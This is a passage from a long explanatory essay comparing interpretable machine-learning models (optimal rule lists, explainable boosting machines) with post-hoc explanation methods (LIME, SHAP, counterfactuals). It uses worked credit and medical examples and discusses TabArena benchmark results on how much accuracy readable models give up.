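where a leaf is an end point of the tree. With λ at 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than 1 percentage point. A tree with no splits is wrong half the time and scores 0.51. Splitting on either drug alone still leaves half the cases wrong and scores 0.52, so a greedy program that stops when no split helps will stop there. The tree that tests both drugs has four leaves and no errors, and it scores 0.04.

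There are far too many possible trees to check one by one, so newer programs rule out large groups of them at once. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, did this for rule lists, which are if-then rules applied in order. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.33, and the first four rules of another list misclassify 30 percent of all cases. Every list that begins with those four rules scores at least 0.34, because later rules cannot undo earlier mistakes, so the program discards all of these lists without examining them.

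When no candidates remain, the program has proved that its best list is optimal for the training data, given the available conditions. If this list predicts badly, the developer knows that the problem is the class of models or the conditions, not the search.

These programs are now fast enough for many practical problems. Rudin and colleagues show a tree with seven leaves that a program found for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds. The tree is right about 72 percent of the time, roughly as often as boosted trees. They also report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set. Another program lists every good tree, so a user can choose one that fits what experts know.

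Explainable boosting machines need a different procedure because they consist of curves. Training starts from the average risk. The program fits a small tree to the errors of the current predictions, using only the first input, say age, and adds a small fraction of that tree to the age curve. It then does the same for the next input with the errors that remain. After the last input it returns to the first and repeats the cycle, up to thousands of times. The final age curve is the sum of all the scaled-down age trees.

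The small steps matter when inputs overlap. Suppose two columns are copies of each other and should together add 1.0 to a person's score. If the program added each tree in full, the first column would get the whole 1.0 and the second nothing. If it adds only 1 percent of each tree, the first gets 0.5025 and the second 0.4975, so the order of the columns hardly matters. Nori and colleagues give this as the reason for the very low learning rate, and note that it makes training somewhat slower.

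After fitting a curve for each input, the program ranks pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they explain and adds the highest-ranked pairs. The pneumonia model used 10 of 1,035 possible pairs.

### Three rules and COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues applied their program to records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person would be arrested again within two years. The program produced this list.

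| Order | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male and aged 18 to 20 | Arrest |
| 2 | Aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| 3 | More than three prior offences | Arrest |
| 4 | Everyone else | No arrest |

COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors. In tests on the Florida records, the rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent.

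The result suggests that the courts gain little from the secrecy of COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, the model would be interpretable if the company published it. Angelino and colleagues' comparison with random forests is more relevant, because random forests are complex and were no more accurate than the rule lists on these data.

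A long questionnaire also creates more chances for typing errors. If staff mistype 1 percent of the answers, 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin adds that the COMPAS score leaves out how serious the current offence is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but many may not know that the score omits it. The three rules omit it too, but anyone who reads them can see that.

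The same reader can find plenty to object to in the list, which predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 30-year-old with three prior offences. Angelino and colleagues themselves warn against basing policy on such lists, because they are not causal and do not account for the harm done by each of the two kinds of error.

### What people can misread

A reader of the pneumonia model can easily misunderstand its inputs. For example, the model uses blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney damage. A value of 0 usually means that nobody measured it, probably because the patient looked healthy. The model predicts a lower risk when the value is 0, which a reader might mistake for evidence that very low levels protect patients. Asthma was similarly a proxy for receiving intensive care.

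Defenders of readable models can reply that the curve correctly shows what the model computes, and that a doctor who finds it odd can ask why. A black box would have the same misleading input, but it would be harder to see. This is a good reply when the reader knows how the hospital collects its data, but it is less help to a patient, or to a loan officer who has only the curve.

Correlated inputs cause a harder problem because what a model attributes to one input can change when developers add another, as in Lipton's vaccination example. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that adding an input closely correlated with asthma would probably make the asthma term raise the predicted risk instead of lowering it. A model's curve for an input may therefore differ from that input's effect on patients.

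This also makes repairs less certain. In the example of the two identical columns, deleting one leaves half the effect in place. In the pneumonia model, the wheezing input may carry part of asthma's apparent benefit. Setting the asthma term to zero would not remove that part, and retraining without asthma might shift even more of the effect to wheezing. Developers can compare many good models to see how much a curve varies, but this does not tell them which curve is true of patients. For causal questions, Rudin recommends separate methods, such as comparing people who are almost identical except in one respect.

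*Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), a study of childhood asthma attacks in coastal Virginia, illustrates both this problem and the limits of Rudin's claim about accuracy. A simple linear model made the pollutant sulphur dioxide look protective. Sparse models that included pairs of inputs removed this implausible result but still predicted less well than a neural network.

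Caruana and colleagues also trained a much larger GAM, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its AUC of 0.783 was practically the same as that of boosted trees. Nobody can study that many curves, so the researchers show the terms that matter most for each patient. Each term's contribution to the prediction is exact, unlike an approximation made by a second model, but a list of the top six can leave out many smaller contributions that matter together.

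### The cost of building them

Rudin agrees that interpretable models can take considerable effort to build. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand. Software can now find a near-optimal one within minutes if there are not too many inputs, but an expert in the field still has to choose the inputs and check the result. Rudin argues that when the decisions are serious, this time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model.

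She thinks only policy can overcome the commercial obstacle, because a company can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore proposed that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

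The stronger rule would be hard to enforce because someone has to decide what counts as equally accurate. In the noise example, a test with 1,000 cases per model could not reliably distinguish two models whose error rates differed by 2.4 percentage points. The weaker rule requires only a comparison that a careful developer would make anyway.

By 2024, Rudin and colleagues were recommending interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions, especially where outcomes are noisy and such models have done well on similar problems. They allow exceptions for models that are 100 percent accurate, for tasks where nobody needs a reason, such as outlining an organ in a scan, and for problems where building an interpretable model is impractical. The last exception could be broad, because a company could claim it after making little effort to build one.

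## The case for explaining a complex model after training

Dana's lender could also keep its 500 trees and use a separate method to explain each decision. The people who build such methods partly agree with Rudin. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that a simple model needs no explanation beyond itself. For a complex model, they propose an "explanation model", a simpler model that approximates the complex one.

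The approximation leaves things out by design. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful to a model unless it describes the whole model. They aim instead for local fidelity, which means the explanation should match the model on cases close to the one being explained. None of the three methods below is meant to reproduce the full computation.

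### LIME

LIME is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only a model's outputs, so it works for trees and neural networks alike. To explain Dana's 62 percent, the software makes thousands of altered copies of her record and runs each through the ensemble. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like her real record.

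To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the software makes just four copies and changes only her external risk estimate. The risks below are invented.

| External risk estimate | Ensemble's risk | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 70% | 0.02 |
| 63 | 68% | 0.37 |
| 68 (Dana) | 62% | 1.00 |
| 73 | 48% | 0.37 |
| 78 | 45% | 0.02 |

Each weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from Dana's real estimate and σ, here 5, sets the width of the neighbourhood. The best-fitting line falls by 1.9 percentage points of risk for each extra point on the estimate. If the average applicant has an estimate of 72, Dana's 68 adds about 7.5 percentage points to her risk. The line is an approximation, and at 68 it gives 60.2 percent instead of 62.

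The slope also depends on σ. If σ is 10, the distant copies count for more and the slope falls to 1.5. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that a badly chosen neighbourhood can pick up noise instead of the model's behaviour.

In practice, LIME alters many inputs at once and looks for the explanation g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, and L is the squared difference between the outputs of f and g on the altered copies, weighted by the closeness π. Ω penalizes complexity, for which Ribeiro and colleagues set a limit on the number of inputs. With a limit of three, the program selects three inputs and fits a weight to each, so Dana would get a list of three facts that raised or lowered her risk. In 2016 a laptop could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 copies.

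For text, the program deletes words instead of changing numbers, and for images it greys out patches. This limits what an explanation can express. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model labels sepia photographs "retro", and no list of patches can explain that label because the colour covers the whole image. A linear explanation will also be wrong if the model's output is highly non-linear even among close neighbours. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how far the explanation differs from the model's output on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

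### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each input. They asked which numbers would satisfy three conditions:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the attributions add up exactly to the model's output.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case gets zero.
- Consistency: if developers change the model so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

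Only one set of numbers meets all three conditions. These are the Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies the rule to inputs:

φi = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes input i. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change in that expected output from learning input i after those in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. So the software reveals Dana's facts one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages those changes over all possible orders.

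Suppose another lender, most of whose customers repay, has a model whose only inputs are the external estimate and the number of satisfactory accounts. The model's expected risk for Dana is 0.10 with neither input known, 0.20 with only her estimate, 0.15 with only her number of accounts, and 0.50 with both.

If the estimate comes first, it adds 0.10 to the risk, raising it from 0.10 to 0.20. If it comes second, it adds 0.35, raising the risk from 0.15 to 0.50. The average is 0.225. The accounts add 0.05 if they come first and 0.30 if they come second, an average of 0.175. The starting risk and the two averages add up to the final risk, as local accuracy requires (0.10 + 0.225 + 0.175 = 0.50).

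Alone, the two facts add 0.10 and 0.05. The remaining 0.25, which is most of the increase, appears only when both are present. SHAP gives half of that 0.25 to each input, so the list does not show that the facts had a combined effect. A purely additive model, described in the second column below, gives exactly the same attributions.

| | Model with interaction | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact known | 0.10 | 0.10 |
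| Estimate only | 0.20 | 0.325 |
| Accounts only | 0.15 | 0.275 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attribution to estimate | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Attribution to accounts | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Dana would receive the same list from both lenders, but the difference between the models would matter to her. Suppose both lenders refuse anyone whose risk is above 0.30. If she kept her estimate but had other applicants' account histories, her average risk would be 0.20 under the first model, which is below the limit, and 0.325 under the second, which is still too high.

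Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that both LIME and Shapley values have this limitation. An extension of SHAP reports interactions between pairs of inputs separately, so it would distinguish the two models. But a list of every pair in Dana's file would be far too long for her.

The calculation can also be long, because the formula needs v(S) for every set of inputs, and 23 inputs have more than 8 million sets. Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut using LIME. They proved that LIME's weighted regression produces Shapley values if the weights follow one particular formula, which depends only on how many inputs are present.

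The two-input model shows why this works. The special weights force the explanation to give 0.10 with no inputs and 0.50 with both, so the two attributions must sum to 0.40. The one-input cases alone would give attributions of 0.10 and 0.05, which sum to only 0.15. Least squares splits the missing 0.25 equally between them, which again gives 0.225 and 0.175. With more inputs, the software can fit the regression to a sample of the input sets. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a version called TreeSHAP computes exact values for tree models, such as Dana's ensemble, without going through every set.

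Even exact Shapley values depend on how unknown inputs are handled. Most models cannot run with a blank, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other applicants' records and averages the outputs. This can create combinations that no real applicant has. Another version draws the missing values only from applicants who resemble Dana on the known inputs, but it can give credit to an input that the model never uses. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares eight definitions of Shapley values, so two lenders that both use SHAP may be calculating different quantities.

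Given a definition of "unknown", SHAP is therefore meant to divide the gap between Dana's prediction and an average one exactly among her facts. It does not show what would happen if she changed one of them.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) starts from what an applicant can do with an explanation. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and says it would have granted the loan if they had earned £45,000. The paper calls this a counterfactual explanation because it describes a case that did not happen but would have had a different result.

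To find one, the software searches for an altered record x′ that solves

minimize over x′, maximize over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the real record, f is the model and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term penalizes missing that output, and d measures how much the record has changed. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. For a neural network, this is like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the record changes. The output of Dana's trees changes in jumps, so her lender would need a different search, such as trying many altered records.

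Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it varies from person to person, and adding up the results. A change in an input that varies widely therefore counts for less. Minimizing this distance also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose the ensemble would accept Dana if her external estimate were 72 instead of 68, or if she had 16 satisfactory accounts instead of 10. If the median absolute deviation is 5 for the estimate and 10 for the accounts, dividing each change by its deviation gives distances of 4/5, or 0.8, for the estimate and 6/10, or 0.6, for the accounts. The change in accounts is then smaller. Without the division, the distances are 4 and 6, and the change in the estimate is smaller. The ensemble might also accept her if both inputs changed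 by smaller amounts. Which change is smallest depends on the distance someone chooses, and even then there may be ties.

A poor choice of distance can give absurd answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. They then looked for the smallest change to each student's inputs that would have given an average prediction. For a student with an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, a distance that ignored how much each input varies led to a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Their preferred distance kept the grade average at 3.7 and changed the exam score to 32.4.

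For the two Black students in the example, the explanation also changed their race to white. This is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. An explanation that does not change race does not rule out an effect of race, because it shows only one way to change the result.

This form suits applicants because they can use it without knowing about trees or weights. Wachter and colleagues say it can help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. If Dana already has 16 satisfactory accounts, she can tell from the explanation that the lender may have rejected her because of an error in her file. The lender also does not have to publish its model, which removes one of its reasons to refuse an explanation.

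A counterfactual is less dependable as advice. Dana cannot set her external estimate directly, since it summarizes other facts about her. She could open six more accounts, but each application might add a credit inquiry, and the explanation assumes that her number of inquiries stays the same. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because it would be very hard to model accurately how the inputs affect one another. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly for what those people can change.

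Counterfactual explanations are also less suited to images. A tiny change to the pixels can change a network's answer even though a person sees the same picture. The changed image is mathematically a nearby counterfactual, but it gives a person no usable reason for the answer.

### The advantages of keeping the complex model

The main argument for all three methods is that they do not change the model. A hospital can add explanations to its most accurate model without causing the model to miss more diagnoses, so London's objection to simpler models does not apply. The explanation may leave out interactions between inputs, but the model still uses them.

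Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, give a rough estimate of how much better complex models predict on tabular data. Four kinds of complex model had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model trained directly on the same outcomes and 0.895 for an additive model rebuilt from the SHAP values. A lender that keeps the complex model therefore gets somewhat better predictions than either kind of additive model could give it.

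Rudin's side can use the same numbers. The curves built from SHAP carried no more information about the outcomes than the additive model did, so a lender that can accept an AUC 0.017 lower could use the additive model and give exact reasons. Molnar and colleagues, who recommend ways to use these explanation methods properly, themselves advise developers to start with simple models and choose a complex one only if its advantage is large enough to matter.

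The argument is stronger for images and text, where no fully readable model comes close to the accuracy of the best networks. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why a Google image network ranked "electric guitar" first for a picture of an acoustic guitar. The explanation highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable, and producing it did not require redesigning or retraining the network.

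Because LIME works on any model, a developer can also use it to compare very different models in the same terms, or replace one model with another without changing how the explanations look. Each type of readable model has its own form of explanation, such as points, curves or rules, so users may have to learn a new form when developers switch models.

Developers can also use explanations to find faults that held-out testing misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 percent of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

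They also trained a version without many of these words. Its accuracy was lower on held-out posts, at 88.6 percent, but higher on a new collection of web pages about religion, at 69.0 percent against the original's 57.3. Someone who chose by held-out accuracy alone would have picked the worse model. People with no training in machine learning could also improve the classifier by striking out irrelevant words from LIME's lists.

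This partly answers the pneumonia case. If the hospital's neural network had learned that asthma lowers risk, an explanation for a patient with asthma might well have shown it, but a developer would have had to look at such a patient. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure that picks a small set of cases to inspect. Inputs count as more important if they carry weight in many explanations. At each step, the procedure adds the case whose explanation covers the greatest total importance among inputs not yet covered. It is guaranteed to reach at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage. But an input that matters for only a few patients, as pregnancy might have, adds little to the total and could be left out.

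### How people use the methods now

UK financial firms were already using these methods widely by 2024. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms. Among those using AI, 81 percent used some explanation method and 64 percent used SHAP. Boosted trees were the most common type of model, accounting for 32 percent of uses. Dana's lender, which used a boosted ensemble and gave a short list of reasons, would have been fairly typical.

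Lenders in the United States must give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that they now have to find those reasons for complex models as well as scorecards, and *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes SHAP as a way to find them. A lender that retrains its model regularly does not want the reasons to change each time, so the 2025 study trained 100 models that differed only in their random starting point and compared how SHAP ranked the inputs.

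A language model can then turn SHAP values into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines a set-up in which the language model receives a person's three largest SHAP values, the facts in their record and the predicted risk, and writes that person an explanation. The explanation may be easier to read than a list of numbers, but it draws on only three SHAP values, and someone has to check the language model's wording.

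*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* recommends LIME for a quick list of what mattered most in one patient's prediction. It advises against using LIME to describe a model's predictions as a whole, because the results can vary with the random copies. It also notes that LIME's numbers, unlike SHAP's, do not add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline, so a doctor cannot easily tell whether something is missing.

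Specialists in language processing use the same tools. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts who worked on tasks such as detecting hate speech and matching résumés to jobs. Eight mentioned SHAP and seven mentioned LIME, and some used other methods alongside them to compare the results. Only four of the 15 said their explanation methods achieved what they wanted.

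## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

Breiman and Rudin disagree partly about how much worse readable models predict on tabular data. Researchers have tried to settle this factual question by running many kinds of model on many data sets.

### Comparisons of readable and complex models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven other common kinds of model on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned every model extensively, which took 68,500 training runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This means only that the interpretable model is not always less accurate, which could be true even if GAMs did slightly worse on most data sets.

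*The Non-linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2022) compares the accuracy of interpretable and black-box models on 90 classification data sets. The black box was more accurate on 69 percent of them. The difference was small in most of those cases but very large in a few, so a developer learns little from the average about any particular problem.

Researchers who compared models for traffic prediction, however, found that the more interpretable models tended to be less accurate. A correlation like this depends on how researchers score interpretability and which models they include. A single very poor linear model can produce a negative correlation even if the best GAM matches the best black box.

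*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is broader, with 16 methods and 216 data sets, but it compares interpretable models only with one another. A developer can use it to choose among those models, but not to find out how much accuracy is lost by ruling out a black box.

None of these comparisons includes the models that now predict best on tables, which work quite differently from boosted trees.

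### How tabular foundation models predict

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained once on a huge number of tables, which other people can then apply to their own tables without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained entirely on artificial tables. To make each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, runs random numbers through it, and picks some of the resulting columns as inputs and one as the outcome. The model receives some rows with their outcomes and must predict the rest. To score Dana, a lender would give the trained model her record and those of its past borrowers, including who defaulted. The network relates the cells in each column and each row to one another, compresses each record into a list of numbers, and compares Dana's list with those of the past borrowers. In TabPFN-3.5, a model from the company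 Prior Labs, the final step for a yes-or-no outcome is roughly a weighted vote. If the borrowers who defaulted carry 62 percent of the weight, Dana's predicted risk is 62 percent.

A vote among similar borrowers is hard to explain when the network determines which borrowers count as similar, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the network has 220 million weights. By default, the software also averages eight such predictions, each made on a differently shuffled copy of the table.

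### Reading the TabArena leaderboard

The most useful public comparison is TabArena, a leaderboard to which developers can submit new models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier research and kept 51 for it. They dropped duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images and data that had not been published for a real prediction task. Most models appear in up to three versions: one with default settings, one with the best of about 200 settings, and an ensembled version, which is a weighted average of models with different settings.

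Cheng and colleagues reproduce the leaderboard from October 2026, which had 99 entries. The table shows six of them. CatBoost, like XGBoost, is a program for boosted trees.

| Entry | Place | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1 | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 4 | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost, ensembled | 27 | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM, ensembled | 58 | 1,254 | 20.6% |
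| Random forest, ensembled | 74 | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model, ensembled | 94 | 988 | 33.8% |

Elo is a rating system from chess. Here each data set works like a match between every two entries, and the entry with the lower error wins. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that the higher-rated entry wins:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

CatBoost is rated 146 points above the EBM, so it should be more accurate than the EBM on 1/(1 + 10^(−0.365)), or about 70 percent, of data sets. Kumo-Tabular's 703-point lead over the EBM gives 98 percent. The EBM should beat the random forest on 61 percent of data sets and the linear model on 82 percent. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, because the scale is set by arbitrarily giving a random forest with default settings a rating of 1,000.

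Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a narrow loss for the EBM counts the same as a wide one. On FICO's home-equity records, one of the 51 data sets and the kind of file that Dana's lender would use, the best model in the 2025 results had an AUC of 0.801 and the EBM had 0.799. On a data set about employees' access to computer systems at Amazon, CatBoost scored 0.883 and the EBM scored 0.842.

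Improvability measures the size of the difference. For one data set, it is

(error − lowest error) / error × 100%

where the lowest error is that of the best entry on that data set. TabArena then averages the figure over all data sets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.800, which is an error of 0.200. An improvability of 20.6 percent means that the best entry's error is 20.6 percent lower, or 0.159, so its AUC is 0.841. If CatBoost's improvability on the same data were 16.7 percent, its error would be 0.159/0.833, or 0.191, and its AUC 0.809. In this example, replacing the EBM with CatBoost gains 0.009, and replacing it with the best entry gains 0.041.

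The same percentage represents a smaller gain in AUC on an easy task. If the EBM's AUC were 0.980, an improvability of 20.6 percent would put the best entry at only 0.984. Nobody knows in advance which entry will be best on a given data set. The best entry also changes from one data set to the next, which is why even Kumo-Tabular has an improvability above zero.

The EBM was much closer to the top in June 2025, when Erickson and colleagues gave it a rating of 1,292, 22nd of 44 entries. Ensembled CatBoost had 1,489, and the leader, a neural network called RealMLP, had 1,569. RealMLP was expected to beat the EBM 83 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the leader sixteen months later.

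The EBM has probably not become less accurate, as the benchmark still has 51 data sets, but its competition has changed. The EBM's improvability was 14.4 percent in 2025, so the lowest error on a data set was on average about 86 percent of the EBM's. By October 2026, the lowest error was on average about 79 percent of the EBM's. The EBM's gap to CatBoost fell from 197 points to 146 over the same period, but the EBM did not necessarily improve. The software fits all the ratings together, so new entries can shift the gap between two old ones.

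Rudin's claim that interpretable models rarely lose accuracy on tabular data is better supported when they are compared with boosted trees than with the foundation models that have since outperformed boosted trees.

### Where the gap is large

The EBM falls much further behind CatBoost when the outcome is a quantity, such as a price, than when it is a category. On the 38 classification data sets in the October 2026 leaderboard, CatBoost leads by 98 points, which means it beats the EBM about 64 percent of the time. On the 13 data sets with a numerical outcome, it leads by 371 points, a win rate of about 89 percent. The EBM also ranks slightly below the random forest on those 13, although with so few data sets its rating could easily be off by more than 100 points.

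Erickson and colleagues also list the 2025 results for each data set. The table below gives the results for seven data sets, using the ensembled versions of the EBM and CatBoost. The last column shows the best result from any single type of model.

| Task | Measure | EBM | CatBoost | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default on home-equity credit | AUC | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Default on credit cards | AUC | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
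| Return to hospital with diabetes | AUC | 0.665 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | AUC | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Drivers accepting a coupon | AUC | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | Typical error | 1.94 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| Physical properties of proteins | Typical error | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |

AUC should be high and the typical error low. (The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

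For Dana's lender, an EBM was almost as accurate as the best model. Its AUC was only 0.002 lower, which is less than the variation of about 0.004 or 0.005 between test splits.

Of the 30 data sets with a yes-or-no outcome, the EBM was within 0.010 of the highest AUC on 20 and within 0.020 on 27. It trailed by 0.040 to 0.045 on the other three, which were the coupons data, the Amazon data and a software-defect data set. This count puts the EBM at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it compares one model with whichever other model did best on each data set. On the other hand, the comparison did not yet include the newest foundation models.

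A small difference in AUC can still matter when both scores are high. On the Polish data, the EBM's AUC is just 0.017 below the best model's. But given 1,000 pairs of companies, each with one that went bankrupt and one that survived, the EBM would rank 36 pairs wrongly and the best model 19. A bank that lends to companies might well want the best model.

The wing and protein results fit Rudin's point about noise, since physical measurements largely determine those outcomes and so a more flexible model has more patterns to capture. But noise cannot be the whole explanation. Whether a driver accepts a coupon is a matter of human choice, and the EBM still trailed by 0.045 on the coupon data, which come from a paper Rudin co-wrote about learning readable rules. Acceptance probably depends on many combinations of factors, such as the kind of coupon, the time of day and who else is in the car,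 and an EBM includes only a limited number of pairs.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

TabArena includes only data sets for which a random split into training and test records makes sense. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) explains this limitation with two people who have the same records of card payments. One wants to find past frauds, so she can test a model on a random sample. The other wants to stop future frauds, so he has to train on earlier payments and test on later ones. With a random split, his model could use patterns that would not be available in practice, and the test would overstate its performance. Dana's lender is in the same position as the second person, because it will use its model on people who have not applied yet.

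The paper tests 11 models on 142 data sets. Some of these call for splitting the training and test data by time, and others by group, so that a model has to make predictions for, say, a hospital that contributed no training records. The choice of split affects which model looks best. When the researchers also tried random splits on two of the grouped data sets, the ranking of the models changed considerably.

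The foundation models of mid-2026 did very well on ordinary tables of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned conventional models beat them on larger tables and on groups that weren't in the training data. The foundation models were also behind on data split by time, mainly because those tables tend to be large. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed these gaps, although older, tuned neural networks still lead on large, grouped and time-ordered data.

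The EBM is missing from this comparison and from the October 2026 version of its leaderboard, which has 41 entries, so these results don't show whether an EBM gives up more or less accuracy when conditions change. The only readable entries are linear models. Ensembled XGBoost should beat the best of them on about three data sets in four, so simplicity alone evidently does not protect a model against such changes.

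TabArena also provides little evidence about some of the noisy, high-stakes decisions that Rudin cares about most. Erickson and colleagues excluded tasks that raise obvious ethical concerns, and none of the 51 data sets is about arrests or parole. The benchmark includes some noisy tasks, such as predicting whether diabetes patients will return to hospital. No single model scored above 0.672 on that task, and the EBM came within 0.007 of that score. Foundation models might do worse on noisier data than their ratings suggest. Cheng and colleagues discard artificial tables whose outcome is too hard to predict, and warn that this may make their model perform worse on real problems with a weak signal.

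TabArena also leaves out improvements to the data, since it gives every model the same fixed table. Erickson and colleagues note that further work on the inputs could raise accuracy and change the ranking. The benchmark therefore cannot measure a gain like the one Rudin reported from the manhole project, where engineers who could read the models found errors in the data. It also cannot show whether an expert with a black box and a good explanation method would have found the same errors.

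The readable models on the leaderboard are the EBM, linear models and APLR, a method that builds its curves from straight pieces and has a rating of 1,185. The leaderboard includes no scorecards, rule lists or single small trees, so the EBM's results do not show how much accuracy a lender would give up by using a five-line scorecard. That loss may be larger. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the FICO data, the additive model did about as well as XGBoost, but the single tree scored about 0.03 lower than both.

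The best EBM entry may also be less readable than an ordinary EBM. The ensembled version combines EBMs with different settings, and even the default version averages eight models, each trained on a different seven-eighths of the training data. If the software averages the models' scores on the log-odds scale, the result is another additive model whose curves are averages of the original curves. If it averages probabilities instead, the result is generally not additive, and a reader would have to work through several sets of curves. The models may also use different pairs of inputs, which would leave more grids to inspect.

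A developer who doesn't want the extra averaging across settings can use the default EBM, rated 1,192. The ensembled EBM should beat it on 59 percent of data sets, so the loss is small. Default CatBoost, rated 1,361, should beat the default EBM on about 73 percent.

Some of the people who built TabArena also developed models it ranks, including early versions of TabPFN, and several now work for Prior Labs. They disclose this and publish their code and results, so others can check the scores.

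### Attempts to close the gap

Training a readable model on a stronger model's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes can improve it. This is called distillation, and the stronger model, or teacher, can be a foundation model. Suppose ten past borrowers had the same external risk estimate as Dana, and each had a 30 percent chance of defaulting. The share who actually default varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and a GAM trained on the outcomes will fit some of that variation. A good teacher would give each borrower a probability near 30 percent, which makes the GAM's curve steadier. The lender can also use the teacher's predictions for invented applicants to fill in parts of the curve where there are few real records.

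The improvement should be greatest on small data sets, where chance matters most. But distillation cannot make a GAM represent patterns that its form rules out. In the earlier example of two drugs that cancel each other out, an additive student would learn two flat curves even from a perfect teacher. The student also copies the teacher's mistakes.

The evidence is mixed. Goethals and colleagues found that training readable models to imitate a black box could reduce the loss of accuracy, especially where the black box had been more accurate. But Selbæk and Hammer found that additive models rebuilt from SHAP values performed slightly worse than additive models trained directly on the outcomes.

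Kernel methods take a different approach and predict from similarity to past cases:

f(x) = α1K(x, x1) + α2K(x, x2) + ... + αnK(x, xn)

Here x1 to xn are the past cases, and K is close to 1 for a case very similar to x and close to 0 for a very different one. Training sets the numbers α, which determine how much each past case raises or lowers the prediction. A recent version called xRFM divides the data with a tree, then fits a kernel model in each part. It also learns how much weight to give each input when measuring similarity, and a developer can read those weights.

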